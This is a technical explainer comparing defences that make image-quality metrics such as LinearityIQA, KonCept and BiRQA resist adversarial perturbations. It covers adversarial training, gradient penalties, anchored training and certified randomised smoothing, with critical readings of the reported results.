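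The SecureVQA paper reports that its metric resists attacks better than existing video metrics, with competitive accuracy. Random sampling keeps pieces of the original picture, so it is less likely than denoising to remove the flaws the metric should measure, but it could miss a flaw confined to a small area. An attacker with the model can average gradients over many random grids and pixel changes, so SecureVQA's resistance to that attack matters more than its resistance to perturbations made for a fixed input.

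## Can a metric be trained or built to resist attacks?

Developers can train the metric differently or alter its layers instead of cleaning the image. Retraining changes only the weights, so scoring an image takes no longer than before. An attacker with a copy of the retrained metric can compute its gradients directly, with no separate defence to discover and work around.

### Training on attacked images

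Adversarial training combines an attack with ordinary training:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ is the metric's weights, *y* is the mean opinion score (MOS) of image *x*, and 𝓛 is the training loss, such as the squared error. The inner part finds the perturbation within the budget that makes the prediction worst, and the outer part adjusts the weights to improve the prediction on the perturbed image. Nobody can compute the exact maximum, so developers run a few steps of a gradient attack on each batch, update the weights, and attack the next batch using the updated metric. In the 2025 tests in *Robustness as Architecture*, adversarial training made each pass through LinearityIQA's training images take 1.8 times as long.

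Attacked photographs may look worse than the originals, so the originals' ratings may be wrong for them. Suppose an attack adds enough noise to lower the rating people would give from 70 to 64. Training the metric to predict 70 anyway teaches it not to lower its score for this noise, and after thousands of such examples it may also stop lowering its score for the grain from a cheap camera.

In *Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training* (2024), Chistyakova and colleagues proposed lowering the label of each attacked training image. The developer has the original image, so a full-reference metric such as SSIM or LPIPS can measure the damage from the attack, even when the metric being trained is no-reference. The more the two images differ, the lower the new label. For example, if the new label were the MOS multiplied by SSIM (an invented formula),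 a photograph with an MOS of 70 and an SSIM of 0.95 after the attack would get a label of 66.5.

Gushchin and colleagues raise two objections to this approach in their 2026 work on the full-reference metric BiRQA. Rating studies use different scales, so developers must match the penalty to the scale of each dataset. The metric that sets the penalty may also be vulnerable, and an attack on the metric being trained could then transfer to it and distort the label.

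SSIM's ordinary inaccuracy may be a bigger problem than the attack transferring to it, because the training attack doesn't target SSIM. In the comparison published with BiRQA, SSIM's rank correlation with human scores was 0.948 on LIVE, but 0.727 on TID2013 and only 0.361 on PIPAL, a large dataset of restored images. A penalty based on SSIM is therefore a rough estimate of how much worse people would rate the attacked image, though it can still be better than assuming the rating hasn't changed.

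### Why did larger training budgets give weaker protection?

For the 2024 version of their benchmark, Gushchin and colleagues trained LinearityIQA and KonCept with either an SSIM or an LPIPS label penalty and a budget of 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. They attacked the training images with two steps of APGD, a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adjusts its own step size. The SSIM penalty with a budget of 2/255 gave the best results.

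SSIM penalties gave a higher correlation under attack than LPIPS penalties, although LPIPS usually matches human judgements better. LPIPS is itself a neural network, so it may react to adversarial noise more strongly than people do and lower the labels too far. A small viewing test of attacked training images could check this guess.

Larger training budgets made the metrics less robust but raised their correlation with human scores on unaltered images. Normally the opposite should happen, because a metric has to give up more sensitivity to resist larger changes.

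One possible explanation is that training against attacks with very few steps has a known weakness. To cover 8/255 in two steps, the attack has to take large ones, and a network can learn to make those particular steps fail without becoming less sensitive overall, so an attack with more steps would still defeat it. For example, its gradient at the original image may start to point in a direction that doesn't help the attacker further from that image. The training attack then stops finding images that fool the metric, and the metric goes back to fitting ordinary images, which would raise its clean correlation.

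If this is the cause, training at 8/255 with ten steps should protect better than training with two steps. In 2026, ten-step training at that budget made several full-reference metrics much more robust. This fits the explanation, but those metrics differ too much from LinearityIQA and KonCept to confirm it. The 2025 summary of the benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues doesn't break down results by budget, so the evidence for the pattern comes from two metrics tested in 2024.

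### Training that needs no new labels

Gradient norm regularisation, introduced in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, avoids the labelling problem because it doesn't train on the scores of attacked images. It adds a penalty for large gradients to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_i|g_i|$$

Reducing this sum should make attacks less effective because, as shown earlier, the sum largely determines how far an attack can move the score. A larger λ puts more weight on stability and less on matching the human scores.

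Adjusting the weights to shrink a gradient normally requires the derivative of a derivative, which is expensive for a large network. It is cheaper to move every pixel value a short distance *h* in the direction that raises the score and measure the rise:

$$\sum_i|g_i|\approx\frac{|f(x+h\,\text{sign}(g))-f(x)|}{h}$$

In the earlier invented example, where the gradients added up to 5,898, a step of *h* = 0.001 would raise the score by about 5.9 points, and dividing by *h* recovers the sum. The shifted image resembles an attacked one, but the method doesn't need an estimate of how people would score it, because it only penalises large differences between the metric's scores for the two images.

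The penalty applies to useful sensitivities as well as useless ones. If a certain pattern of faint blockiness is a reliable sign of compression, the metric has to respond to it, but the penalty discourages that response. This may be why the method made HyperIQA less accurate on unaltered images in the 2024 tests.

Developers can also avoid ratings by making a general-purpose network stable before they build a metric on it. CLIP, the network trained to match images with captions, is a natural candidate because several quality metrics already use it. Write φ₀(*x*) for the list of features that the original network computes from an image, and φ(*x*) for the features from the version in training. The developer fine-tunes the second network to solve

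$$\min_\varphi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi_0(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

One defence trains a network to keep the features of an attacked image close to the original features of the unattacked one. The training needs no human ratings, so it can use any photograph. A full-reference metric can then compare two images by the distance between their features, much as LPIPS does.

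But this objective treats every change within the budget as meaningless. At 4/255, it trains the network to ignore faint grain and light compression as well as attacks. That may be acceptable in a metric used to check whether two pictures look broadly alike, but it is a serious fault in one used to choose between two codec settings.

### Changing the layers

*Robustness as Architecture* proposed in 2025 to make the network itself less sensitive, without adversarial training. It inserts a new block near the end of an existing metric, which processes the features in three steps:

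1. A pooling layer makes the feature maps square, because the third step requires it.
2. A convolution halves the number of channels to save memory.
3. A Fourier transform splits the features into wave patterns, and an orthogonal convolution processes them.

The block then restores the original number of channels. Afterwards the researchers remove the 10% of weights that matter least (pruning) and retrain the metric for five epochs to recover its accuracy.

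An orthogonal operation works like a rotation, in that it changes the direction of a perturbation but not its length:

$$\|H(x+\delta)-H(x)\|=\|\delta\|$$

The block's orthogonal layer therefore doesn't amplify an attack, but it doesn't undo amplification by other layers. With one such layer added, the twenty layers in the earlier example could still enlarge a change by up to 38 times. A network made entirely of orthogonal layers would have a provable limit on its response, and some certified metrics use this principle, but one block can't provide that limit.

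The researchers tried three kinds of orthogonal convolution in LinearityIQA, and all three reduced the gain from attacks. But all three also came with the same pooling, smaller number of channels and retraining, any of which may explain the improvement. Putting an ordinary convolution in the same block would show how much the orthogonal layer contributes.

The block's position matters a great deal. Placing it before LinearityIQA's first group of convolutions lowered the clean correlation from 0.926 to 0.766 and gave no protection against a one-step attack. Placing it before the last group left the correlation at 0.923 and reduced the attack's gain by 29%. An early block disturbs the features that all the later pretrained layers depend on. The researchers also argue mathematically for the late position, but the experiment is better evidence because their inequality gives only a lower bound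 on amplification and can't show that amplification is small.

Scoring the test images with LinearityIQA took almost three times as long with the block in its best position, though the paper calls the block's effect on scoring time slight. The researchers added pruning partly to reduce this slowdown. They also replaced the network's activation functions with smoother ones, which preserved accuracy but didn't give strong protection.

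### Comparing the defences on the same metrics

*Robustness as Architecture* compared the block with gradient norm regularisation and adversarial training with corrected labels. All the attacks were designed to raise the score. For the one-step and eight-step PGD attacks, the table gives the area under the curve of average gain against budget, from 2/255 to 10/255. For the universal perturbation, it gives the average gain. Lower is better in all three columns, but values can't be compared across columns.

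| Metric | Defence | Clean correlation | One-step attack | Eight-step attack | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearityIQA | None | 0.926 | 0.409 | 1.821 | 0.465 |
| LinearityIQA | Gradient penalty | 0.904 | 0.305 | 1.479 | 0.190 |
| LinearityIQA | Adversarial training | 0.855 | 0.365 | 1.373 | 0.322 |
| LinearityIQA | New block | 0.921 | 0.261 | 1.481 | 0.360 |
| KonCept | None | 0.915 | 0.359 | 1.190 | 1.276 |
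| KonCept | Gradient penalty | 0.794 | 0.122 | 0.250 | 0.419 |
| KonCept | Adversarial training | 0.815 | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.633 |
| KonCept | New block | 0.884 | 0.244 | 0.534 | 0.396 |
| TReS | None | 0.918 | 0.300 | 1.086 | 0.472 |
| TReS | Gradient penalty | 0.887 | 0.307 | 0.748 | 0.273 |
| TReS | Adversarial training | 0.886 | 0.357 | 1.085 | 0.426 |
| TReS | New block | 0.919 | 0.314 | 1.084 | 0.503 |

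The new block preserves accuracy best. The paper puts the loss at less than 1%. This is true for LinearityIQA and TReS, but KonCept loses 3.4%. Pruning and the retraining after it seem to cause KonCept's loss, because KonCept with the block alone had a correlation of 0.920. The block lowered the correlation of a fourth metric, DBCNN, from 0.873 to 0.838.

The block protects less well than the paper suggests. The paper emphasises the one-step attack, but an attacker with access to the model would use more steps, and against eight steps the block never does better than the gradient penalty. On LinearityIQA the two protect equally well, while on KonCept the attack gains more than twice as much against the block as against the penalty. On TReS the block gives almost no protection.

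The effect of adversarial training also depends heavily on the metric. It removed 93% of the eight-step gain on KonCept, a quarter on LinearityIQA and practically none on TReS. It also halved the universal perturbation's gain on KonCept, a much smaller reduction than it achieved against PGD. The paper's claim that adversarial training protects only against attacks seen during training is therefore too strong.

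Adversarial training and the gradient penalty each reduced KonCept's eight-step gain by at least 79%, but they also lowered its correlation on clean images by 0.100 and 0.121, respectively. Someone who uses the metric mostly on unattacked images might reasonably prefer the undefended version.

These gains can also make a defence look better than it is, because a metric can show a smaller gain just by compressing its scores into a narrower range. The correlation with human scores on attacked images would show whether this had happened, but the comparison includes only the correlation on clean images. The results for LinearityIQA with adversarial training are also uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists its one-step gain as −0.209 instead of 0.365. A negative gain would mean that the attack lowered the score.

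### BiRQA and clean anchors

Adversarial training of full-reference metrics began with *R-LPIPS* (2023), which applied it to LPIPS without correcting the labels. In February 2026, Gushchin and colleagues proposed a different way to handle the labels, along with a new metric, BiRQA.

BiRQA uses hand-written formulas to turn the two images into four maps, which it feeds to its network in place of the images. The maps describe structural similarity (SSIM), local detail, colour differences and fine texture. The researchers chose them after testing more than 300 combinations, and found that adding the raw images made the results worse. The network combines the maps at four sizes, passing information from fine scales to coarse ones and back. It has 5.5 million weights, less than a tenth as many as KonCept, and scores about 15 high-definition images per second on an A100 graphics card.

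#### How the training works

The training method, anchored adversarial training, can also be used with other metrics. It leaves half of each batch unattacked and uses those images as fixed points, or anchors, for the rest:

1. Choose 16 images whose MOS values all lie in a narrow band, a twentieth of the dataset's whole range.
2. Keep eight of them as anchors, including one at each end of the band and the others spread evenly between.
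3. Attack the other eight with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255.
4. Check whether each attacked image still scores between the nearest anchors above and below it.

If *s* is the attacked image's score, *s*₊ and *s*₋ are the scores of the anchors with the next higher and next lower MOS, and *R* is the width of the band, the ranking loss for the image is

$$\ell=\frac{1}{R}\max\{\,s-s_+,\;s_--s,\;0\,\}$$

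For example, suppose the nearest anchors score 51 and 54. An attacked image that scores 60 is 6 points too high, and one that scores 49 is 2 points too low. A score from 51 to 54 adds nothing to the loss. Training minimises two equally weighted losses, the average of the four largest violations in the batch and an ordinary regression loss that keeps the anchors' scores accurate.

This avoids choosing a penalty for each attacked image, but it still relies on the old ratings. On a 100-point scale, the band is 5 points wide and neighbouring anchors are about 0.7 points apart. If an attack makes an image look 6 points worse, the correct new score is well below the lower anchor, and the ranking loss pushes the metric back towards the old score. The researchers say they assume that perturbations are invisible or only slightly visible, which is doubtful at 8/255, as earlier sections explained.

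#### What the error bound proves

Gushchin and colleagues also prove a limit on the largest error in a batch. Let *a* be the largest error on the anchors, *b* the largest gap in MOS between an attacked image and its nearest anchor on either side, and *L* the largest ranking loss. Then the largest error *E* satisfies

$$E\le a+b+RL$$

The bound follows from adding three limits: an attacked image can score at most *RL* above its upper anchor, that anchor can score at most *a* above its own MOS, and the anchor's MOS is at most *b* above the attacked image's. The sum limits how far the score can be too high, and the same argument with the lower anchor covers scores that are too low. In the paper's example, ratings run from 0 to 10, the anchors are accurate to 0.1, the gaps are at most 0.25 and the ranking loss is at most 0.01, so the largest error is 0.1 + 0.25 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.45 points.

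The bound is correct, but it assumes that the ranking loss is already small, which can only be checked by scoring the attacked images in the batch. The paper claims more than this supports. The bound applies only to the attacked images used to compute the loss and doesn't limit what a new attack can do to a new image, yet the paper says it covers the error on any adversarial example as the loss approaches zero. The paper also reports that the errors measured in training never exceeded the bound, but this was guaranteed as long as the bound's assumptions held.

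The ranking loss fell below 0.01 within 500 updates during training, but the metric did less well in testing, where one attack reduced its rank correlation to 0.597. If the 0.45-point limit had also held for test images spread evenly over the ten-point scale, the correlation couldn't have fallen below about 0.95, because an image could have changed places only with others less than 0.9 points away.

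#### Results under attacks not used in training

The researchers trained three metrics in four ways and attacked them on KADID-10k, a dataset of artificially distorted pictures, with a budget of 8/255. The four test attacks were FGSM and FACPA, which appeared in earlier sections; C&W, an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner; and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks that need little manual tuning. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with human scores. "Plain" is adversarial training with the old labels, and "corrected" is the method of Chistyakova and colleagues.

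| Metric | Training | Clean | FGSM | C&W | AutoAttack | FACPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Ordinary | 0.893 | 0.542 | 0.260 | 0.239 | 0.496 |
| LPIPS | Plain | 0.858 | 0.570 | 0.327 | 0.266 | 0.515 |
| LPIPS | Corrected | 0.852 | 0.730 | 0.523 | 0.481 | 0.753 |
| LPIPS | Anchored | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.578 | 0.532 | 0.796 |
| TOPIQ | Ordinary | 0.938 | 0.524 | 0.284 | 0.269 | 0.512 |
| TOPIQ | Plain | 0.879 | 0.533 | 0.305 | 0.314 | 0.509 |
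| TOPIQ | Corrected | 0.892 | 0.839 | 0.513 | 0.552 | 0.760 |
| TOPIQ | Anchored | 0.911 | 0.847 | 0.584 | 0.576 | 0.798 |
| BiRQA | Ordinary | 0.954 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.350 | 0.503 |
| BiRQA | Plain | 0.902 | 0.571 | 0.291 | 0.357 | 0.502 |
| BiRQA | Corrected | 0.907 | 0.801 | 0.573 | 0.560 | 0.788 |
| BiRQA | Anchored | 0.941 | 0.832 | 0.610 | 0.597 | 0.813 |

Anchored training raised BiRQA's correlation under attack from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.83 and lowered it by only 0.013 on unaltered images. The paper's abstract gives the top figure as 0.84, rather than the 0.83 in the detailed results. The drop in accuracy was also small on other image collections. After training on KADID-10k, the anchored version scored 0.968 on LIVE and 0.916 on TID2013, compared with 0.977 and 0.921 for ordinary BiRQA.

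Most of the improvement came with label correction. Plain training barely helped BiRQA, while the corrected version gained 0.21 to 0.29 under every attack. That is a large effect for lowering the labels of attacked images, so the two training methods may also have differed in other ways. The plain version of LPIPS is Gushchin and colleagues' rerun of the R-LPIPS approach, which might do better with other settings.

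The anchors added less. Compared with corrected labels, they raised BiRQA's correlation by 0.025 to 0.037 under attack and by 0.034 on unaltered images, so they may have improved this metric's general accuracy more than its resistance to attacks. The LPIPS results are better evidence of extra robustness, because the gains were 0.021 to 0.055 under attack and only 0.008 on unaltered images. Training LPIPS took 339 minutes with anchors and 101 with corrected labels.

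The researchers also tested the metrics on BAPPS, the forced-choice dataset on which Zhang and colleagues trained LPIPS. The metric has to pick the distorted patch that people found closer to the original, and guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. Anchored BiRQA scored 0.782 without an attack, but only 0.561 under C&W and 0.580 under AutoAttack. Ordinary BiRQA scored 0.350 and 0.376 under the same attacks, so they usually reversed its choice. Anchored training prevented most of these reversals, but left the metric only slightly better than guessing.

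Plain training helped LPIPS much more on this task, raising its accuracy under FGSM from 0.260 to 0.487. A faint perturbation rarely changes which of two patches people would call closer, so the original label is usually still right. The result is consistent with incorrect labels being a large part of the problem on KADID-10k.

On BAPPS, Gushchin and colleagues also compared anchored training with purification. Anchored BiRQA was more accurate than ordinary BiRQA with DiffPure under all five white-box attacks, and also when there was no attack (0.782 vs 0.741). DiffPure did better under the black-box Square attack (0.712 vs 0.690). The researchers suggest that, of all the test attacks, Square is the least like the PGD attack used in training. FGSM is essentially a single large PGD step, so it is hardly a new kind of attack for metrics trained on PGD.

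#### Was any of the attacks adaptive?

The paper doesn't describe any of its attacks as adaptive. This matters less for a retrained metric than for purification, because a white-box attack that uses the new weights already takes the training into account. But BiRQA's texture map could hide gradients. It uses local binary patterns, which record whether each neighbouring pixel is brighter or darker than the central one. A tiny change usually leaves these comparisons the same, so the gradient through the map is zero or misleading.

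An ordinary gradient attack can still work through the other three maps, but its gradients don't show how changes to the image will affect the texture map. An adaptive attacker could get around this the same way as one gets around JPEG's rounding, by replacing each yes-or-no comparison with a smooth curve when computing gradients.

Hidden gradients probably don't explain most of BiRQA's robustness. Anchored training gave TOPIQ almost the same correlations under attack, and TOPIQ doesn't use this texture map. The results also pass two of the checks for a weak attack, since C&W and AutoAttack do more damage than single-step FGSM, and white-box attacks do more damage than black-box ones on BAPPS. An attack designed around the texture map could still lower BiRQA's figures somewhat, and testing one would require no new data or training.

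## What can a certified metric guarantee?

A certificate is a proved limit on how much any perturbation up to a given size can change a metric's score for an image. A valid certificate therefore holds against stronger attacks, including untried ones, if their perturbations stay within that size. Developers can also compute a certificate for a new image, which they cannot do with BiRQA's training bound. But a certificate is useful only if it covers perturbations as large as those in real attacks and the metric's scores stay accurate.

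Most certified quality metrics use randomised smoothing, which scores many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. Smoothing needs only the metric's scores, so it works with any existing network.

### From noisy copies to a proved limit

Median smoothing, which Chiang and others developed for object detection in 2020, has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different Gaussian noise to each, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value.
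2. Score every copy with the metric.
3. Report the median as the image's score.
4. Read the lower and upper limits from two other percentiles of the same list.

The percentiles depend on how the largest allowed perturbation, ε, compares with the noise level. Write *G*(*x* + *u*) for the smoothed score of the perturbed image and *q*ₚ(*x*) for the score that a share *p* of the noisy copies of *x* do not exceed. Then

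$$q_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;G(x+u)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)\quad\text{for all }\|u\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. If ε equals σ, the limits are about the 16th and 84th percentiles. They move in to the 31st and 69th if ε is half of σ, and out to the 2nd and 98th if it is twice σ.

If the noisy copies of a photograph have a median score of 60, a 16th percentile of 57 and an 84th percentile of 64, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm of σ or less can move the smoothed score below 57 or above 64. An attacker can therefore raise it by at most 4 points. These limits don't apply to the original metric's score, which an attacker may still be able to move much further.

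To see where the upper limit comes from, pick a score *t* and let *p* be the share of the noisy copies of *x* that score *t* or less. The attacker shifts the whole cloud of copies by *u*, hoping to push as many as possible above *t*. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to *u*, with all the images scoring *t* or less on the side the cloud is leaving. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.) Only the noise along *u* then matters, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The boundary starts Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the shift brings it closer by ‖*u*‖/σ. The share still scoring *t* or less is therefore at least

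$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|u\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

If this share is at least one half, the new median cannot exceed *t*. When *p* = Φ(ε/σ), the share is at least one half for every allowed perturbation, so *t* is the upper limit. The same argument in the other direction gives the lower limit.

Smoothing doesn't always make a metric more robust. The invented metric from earlier, whose score changes by 0.01 points per unit of pixel value at each of 589,824 values, gains nothing from smoothing if it is perfectly linear. Noise with σ = 0.12 gives its scores a standard deviation of 0.92 points, and an attack with a norm of 0.12 can move the score by the same amount. The limits are correct, but the median of the noisy scores equals the original score, so the smoothed metric is no harder to attack. Smoothing helps when the score rises and falls sharply over distances shorter than the noise,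 because the noisy copies average out those swings.

A website that receives only the attacked image can still use the limits, because distance is the same in both directions. If the original is within ε of the submitted image, the original's smoothed score lies between the limits computed from the submission. But if the attacker changed the image by more than ε, the website may get a narrow interval around a false score.

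### Sampling error, and why the median helps

The theorem uses the exact percentiles over all possible noise, which nobody can compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about randomised smoothing for classifiers, where experimenters have to estimate probabilities from samples and apply confidence bounds before reporting a certificate.

With 2,000 copies and ε equal to σ, about 1,683 scores should fall below the 84th percentile, so the 1,683rd lowest score is the natural estimate of that percentile. But the sample may by chance contain too few high scores, which would make the estimate too low. Using roughly the 1,734th lowest score instead gives a 99.9% chance that the upper limit is high enough. The certificate then holds with a stated probability, and the interval is slightly wider.

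The number of copies also limits how large ε can be. Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic BIQA*, calculated that 2,000 copies allow an ε of at most about 3.3σ, because at larger values the required percentile lies above the highest score in the sample. Allowing for sampling error at 99.9% confidence lowers the maximum to about 2.7σ.

A smoothed metric could report the mean score instead of the median, but a few extreme scores can shift a mean a long way. If 1,980 copies score 60 and 20 score 160, the mean is 61 and the median is still 60. Certificates for a mean, unlike those for a median, therefore usually require known limits on the metric's output, because a very rare copy could otherwise have any score.

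The choice of average has little effect on ordinary accuracy. *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) compared the mean, the median and a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest scores. All three had the same average correlations with human scores at every noise level tested.

### Ten bands instead of a score

Randomised smoothing began as a defence for classifiers, and Gushchin and colleagues adapted that version to quality metrics by turning the score into categories. They divided each metric's range into ten equal bands and added one category for scores below the range and one for scores above it. Every noisy copy votes for a band, and the band with the most votes wins. Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formula for the certified radius, the largest Euclidean norm that cannot change the winner:

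$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here *p*_A is a lower confidence bound on the winning band's share of the votes and *p*_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. With σ = 0.2, *p*_A = 0.80 and *p*_B = 0.15, the radius is about 0.19. If the sample doesn't show clearly which band is ahead, the method abstains.

The guarantee applies only to the band. On a 100-point scale, a photograph that scores 61 and a compressed copy that scores 69 both fall in the band from 60 to 70, so the metric doesn't distinguish them. Two codec settings often differ by less than 10 points. If a photograph scores close to a boundary, the votes split between two bands, and the method either abstains or certifies a very small radius.

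Reporting scores in bands loses detail but barely lowers rank correlation. A perfect metric that reported only ten bands, each containing the same number of images, would still have a correlation of 0.995 with human scores, and with five bands it would have 0.98. Gushchin and colleagues chose ten bands because that number gave the best correlations in their experiments, but those correlations can't show whether ten bands are enough to detect small flaws.

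Bands also make score gaps hard to compare with those of a continuous metric. If the defended score is the middle of the band, an attack that moves an image's score from 61 to 69 produces a gap of zero, but a move from 69.9 to 70.1 produces a gap of 10 points. An average gap of 1% would mean about one image in ten moved by one band, even if many others moved almost as far without crossing a boundary.

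### Certified defences in the 2024 benchmark

The table gives the results, averaged over metrics and attacks, for the six certified methods that Gushchin and colleagues tested in August 2024. The first four use bands. Each attack used only ten images.

| Method | Clean correlation | Attacked correlation | Defended score gap | Certified radius | Abstentions | Certified score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
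| Majority vote | 0.63 | 0.59 | 2.5% | 0.19 | 5.3% | – |
| Vote with denoiser | 0.78 | 0.59 | 11.3% | 0.20 | 6.4% | – |
| Vote with one-step diffusion | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1.2% | 0.19 | 10.3% | – |
| Vote with multi-step diffusion (DensePure) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1.0% | 0.18 | 6.8% | – |
| Median | 0.67 | 0.64 | 10.2% | – | – | 1.34% |
| Median with denoiser | 0.79 | 0.75 | 12.6% | – | – | 1.31% |

The two diffusion methods look best, but ten images are far too few to rank methods that score 0.75 and 0.76. The results also don't show that smoothing preserves accuracy, because the undefended metrics' correlation of 0.748 comes from the full set of 1,000 images rather than these ten. Later, larger tests support only the pattern that removing the added noise before scoring an image recovers much of the lost correlation.

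An arrow in the original table marks higher values in the last column as better, which contradicts the paper's own definition. Gushchin and colleagues define the certified score change as how much the score can move within a fixed distance of the image, so a smaller value is a stronger guarantee. The arrow is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps copied from the radius column, where higher is better. *Stochastic BIQA*, which shares three authors with the benchmark, marks lower values of the same quantity as better. The mistake doesn't affect the comparison much, because 1.34% and 1.31% are practically equal. The main text's failure to give the fixed distance is a bigger problem, because a limit of 1.3% means little without it.

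### How small is a radius of 0.19?

Gushchin and colleagues used images of 512 × 384 pixels. They define pixel values as running from 0 to 255 but don't state the scale of the radius. It is far more likely to be 0 to 1, which is usual for this kind of noise, than 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 255, a change of one level in a single value would have a norm of 1, about five times the radius, so the certificate would cover no other image that an ordinary 8-bit file could store.

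On that scale, changing every value by 2/255 gives the norm of 6.0 calculated earlier, which is about 32 times the radius of 0.19. The radius covers a change of one level in about 2,350 of the 589,824 values, or 0.4%. If the change is spread evenly, each value can move by only a sixteenth of a level, which rounding to whole numbers would erase. Any image within the radius has a PSNR of at least 72 dB, compared with a minimum of 42 dB for an attack at 2/255.

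Adding more noise enlarges the radius but damages the image. Certifying a norm of 6.0 with median smoothing, 2,000 copies and 99.9% confidence would require a σ of at least 2.2. This is more than twice the difference between black and white, so noise would obscure almost all of the image. With σ = 0.18 instead, the required percentile would be so extreme that estimating it would take more than 10²⁴⁰ copies.

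One difficulty is that Gaussian noise naturally suits Euclidean norms, whereas most attacks limit the change to each pixel value. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that other noise distributions can certify other kinds of limit. Even so, neither a Euclidean nor a per-pixel limit is much use against attacks that recolour an image or displace its pixels.

A radius this small still lets the metric respond to real damage, since even light compression usually changes an image by far more than 0.19. The metric loses accuracy because smoothing adds noise. After noise with σ = 0.12 (about 31/255) is added, a photograph with faint grain of 4/255 has less than 1% more total noise than a clean one, so the metric can hardly detect the grain in any single noisy copy.

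### A denoiser trained to keep the ranking

*Stochastic BIQA* tries to recover the accuracy by placing a small denoising network between the added noise and the metric. The certificate remains valid, because the theorem treats the denoiser and the metric together as one function. Ordinary denoisers learn only to restore pixels, so they may smooth away the details on which the quality score depends. In *Stochastic BIQA*, Shumitskaya and colleagues therefore trained theirs with three losses:

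$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}}+C_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}+C_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$$

The pixel loss penalises differences between the denoised image and the original. The ranking loss penalises the network when the metric ranks two images in the opposite order from people. If people prefer photograph A to photograph B but the metric scores their denoised copies 50 and 58, the penalty depends on the 8-point gap, and a larger gap would increase it. The target loss keeps the denoised image's score close to the original's. The metric's weights don't change, but each metric needs its own denoiser for each noise level.

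The November 2024 preprint tested five no-reference metrics, including KonCept and DBCNN, with 2,000 noisy copies per image. The table gives results for the stronger of two settings, with σ = 0.18 and a certified norm of 0.36. "Loss" is the average drop in rank correlation with human scores from the undefended metric. "Width" is the distance between the certified limits as a share of the metric's range.

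| Test images | Median only: loss | Width | Ordinary denoiser: loss | Width | Ranking denoiser: loss | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KonIQ-10k | 0.384 | 5.3% | 0.143 | 6.8% | 0.085 | 4.3% |
| LIVE in the Wild | 0.434 | 5.5% | 0.064 | 8.3% | 0.037 | 7.1% |
| SPAQ | 0.254 | 4.9% | 0.036 | 7.6% | 0.023 | 6.3% |

With the weaker setting (σ = 0.12, certified norm 0.06), the ranking denoiser's losses fell to between 0.014 and 0.061. These results are much more reliable than the benchmark's because they cover a tenth of each dataset, or about 1,000 images for KonIQ-10k. A journal version followed in July 2025.

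On LIVE in the Wild and SPAQ, median smoothing without a denoiser has the narrowest intervals but by far the worst accuracy. Heavy noise probably makes good and bad photographs score alike, which narrows the intervals without making the score more trustworthy. Shumitskaya and colleagues note that the smoothed scores vary less. Dividing the interval width by the spread of the smoothed scores, instead of by the original metric's range, would make the comparison fairer.

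The preprint also reports an attack on 100 photographs with 1,000 gradient steps. At a norm of 0.36, the undefended metrics' scores rose by an average of 5.0% of their range. With the ranking denoiser they rose by 0.14%, and the certificate limited any rise to 2.1% on average. The attack targeted the undefended metric, so an adaptive attack might gain more than 0.14%, but it couldn't exceed the certified limits except through sampling error. In the preprint's stronger setting, the certificate therefore reduces the largest possible average gain from at least 5 points on a 100-point scale to about 2. The guarantee doesn't cover an attack that changes every colour value in a 512 × 384 image by 2/255, because its norm is nearly 17 times as large.

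Certified intervals can also protect a ranking. If one entrant's image has limits of 61 and 65 and another's has limits of 54 and 58, no perturbation within the certified norm can reverse their order. The preprint also bounds how many pairs smoothing itself can reorder, given the largest difference Δ between the smoothed and original scores. This bound is too optimistic because it counts only pairs whose original scores differ by up to Δ. One score can rise by Δ while the other falls by Δ, so pairs up to 2Δ apart can swap.

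The denoiser works less well on kinds of images it wasn't trained on. On artificially distorted pictures from KADID-10k, CLIP-IQA's rank correlation fell by 0.07 to 0.13 when its denoiser was trained on one dataset of photographs, and by 0.04 when it was trained on three. Certification also made scoring about 300 times slower.

A smoothed metric may also be a safer training objective. Shumitskaya and colleagues repeatedly adjusted 100 noisy images to raise their DBCNN score, with a small penalty on pixel error. The final root-mean-square error was 0.173 with ordinary DBCNN, 0.176 with median smoothing and 0.159 with the ranking denoiser. The lower error may be due to the denoiser rather than the smoothing itself, because the denoiser had learned to remove similar noise and its gradients could guide the image towards a cleaner version.

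### Limiting the whole network

LipSim, a full-reference metric that Ghazanfari and others introduced in 2023, avoids both the noise and the sampling. It uses a network whose layers together can never stretch a change in the input. Such a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If φ(*x*) is the list of features it computes, then

$$\|\varphi(x+u)-\varphi(x)\|_2\le\|u\|_2$$

for every image and every perturbation. If the metric measures the distance between the features of two images, an attacker who alters one image by *u* can change the result by at most ‖*u*‖. The limit holds with certainty, and a single run of the network is enough to score the image.

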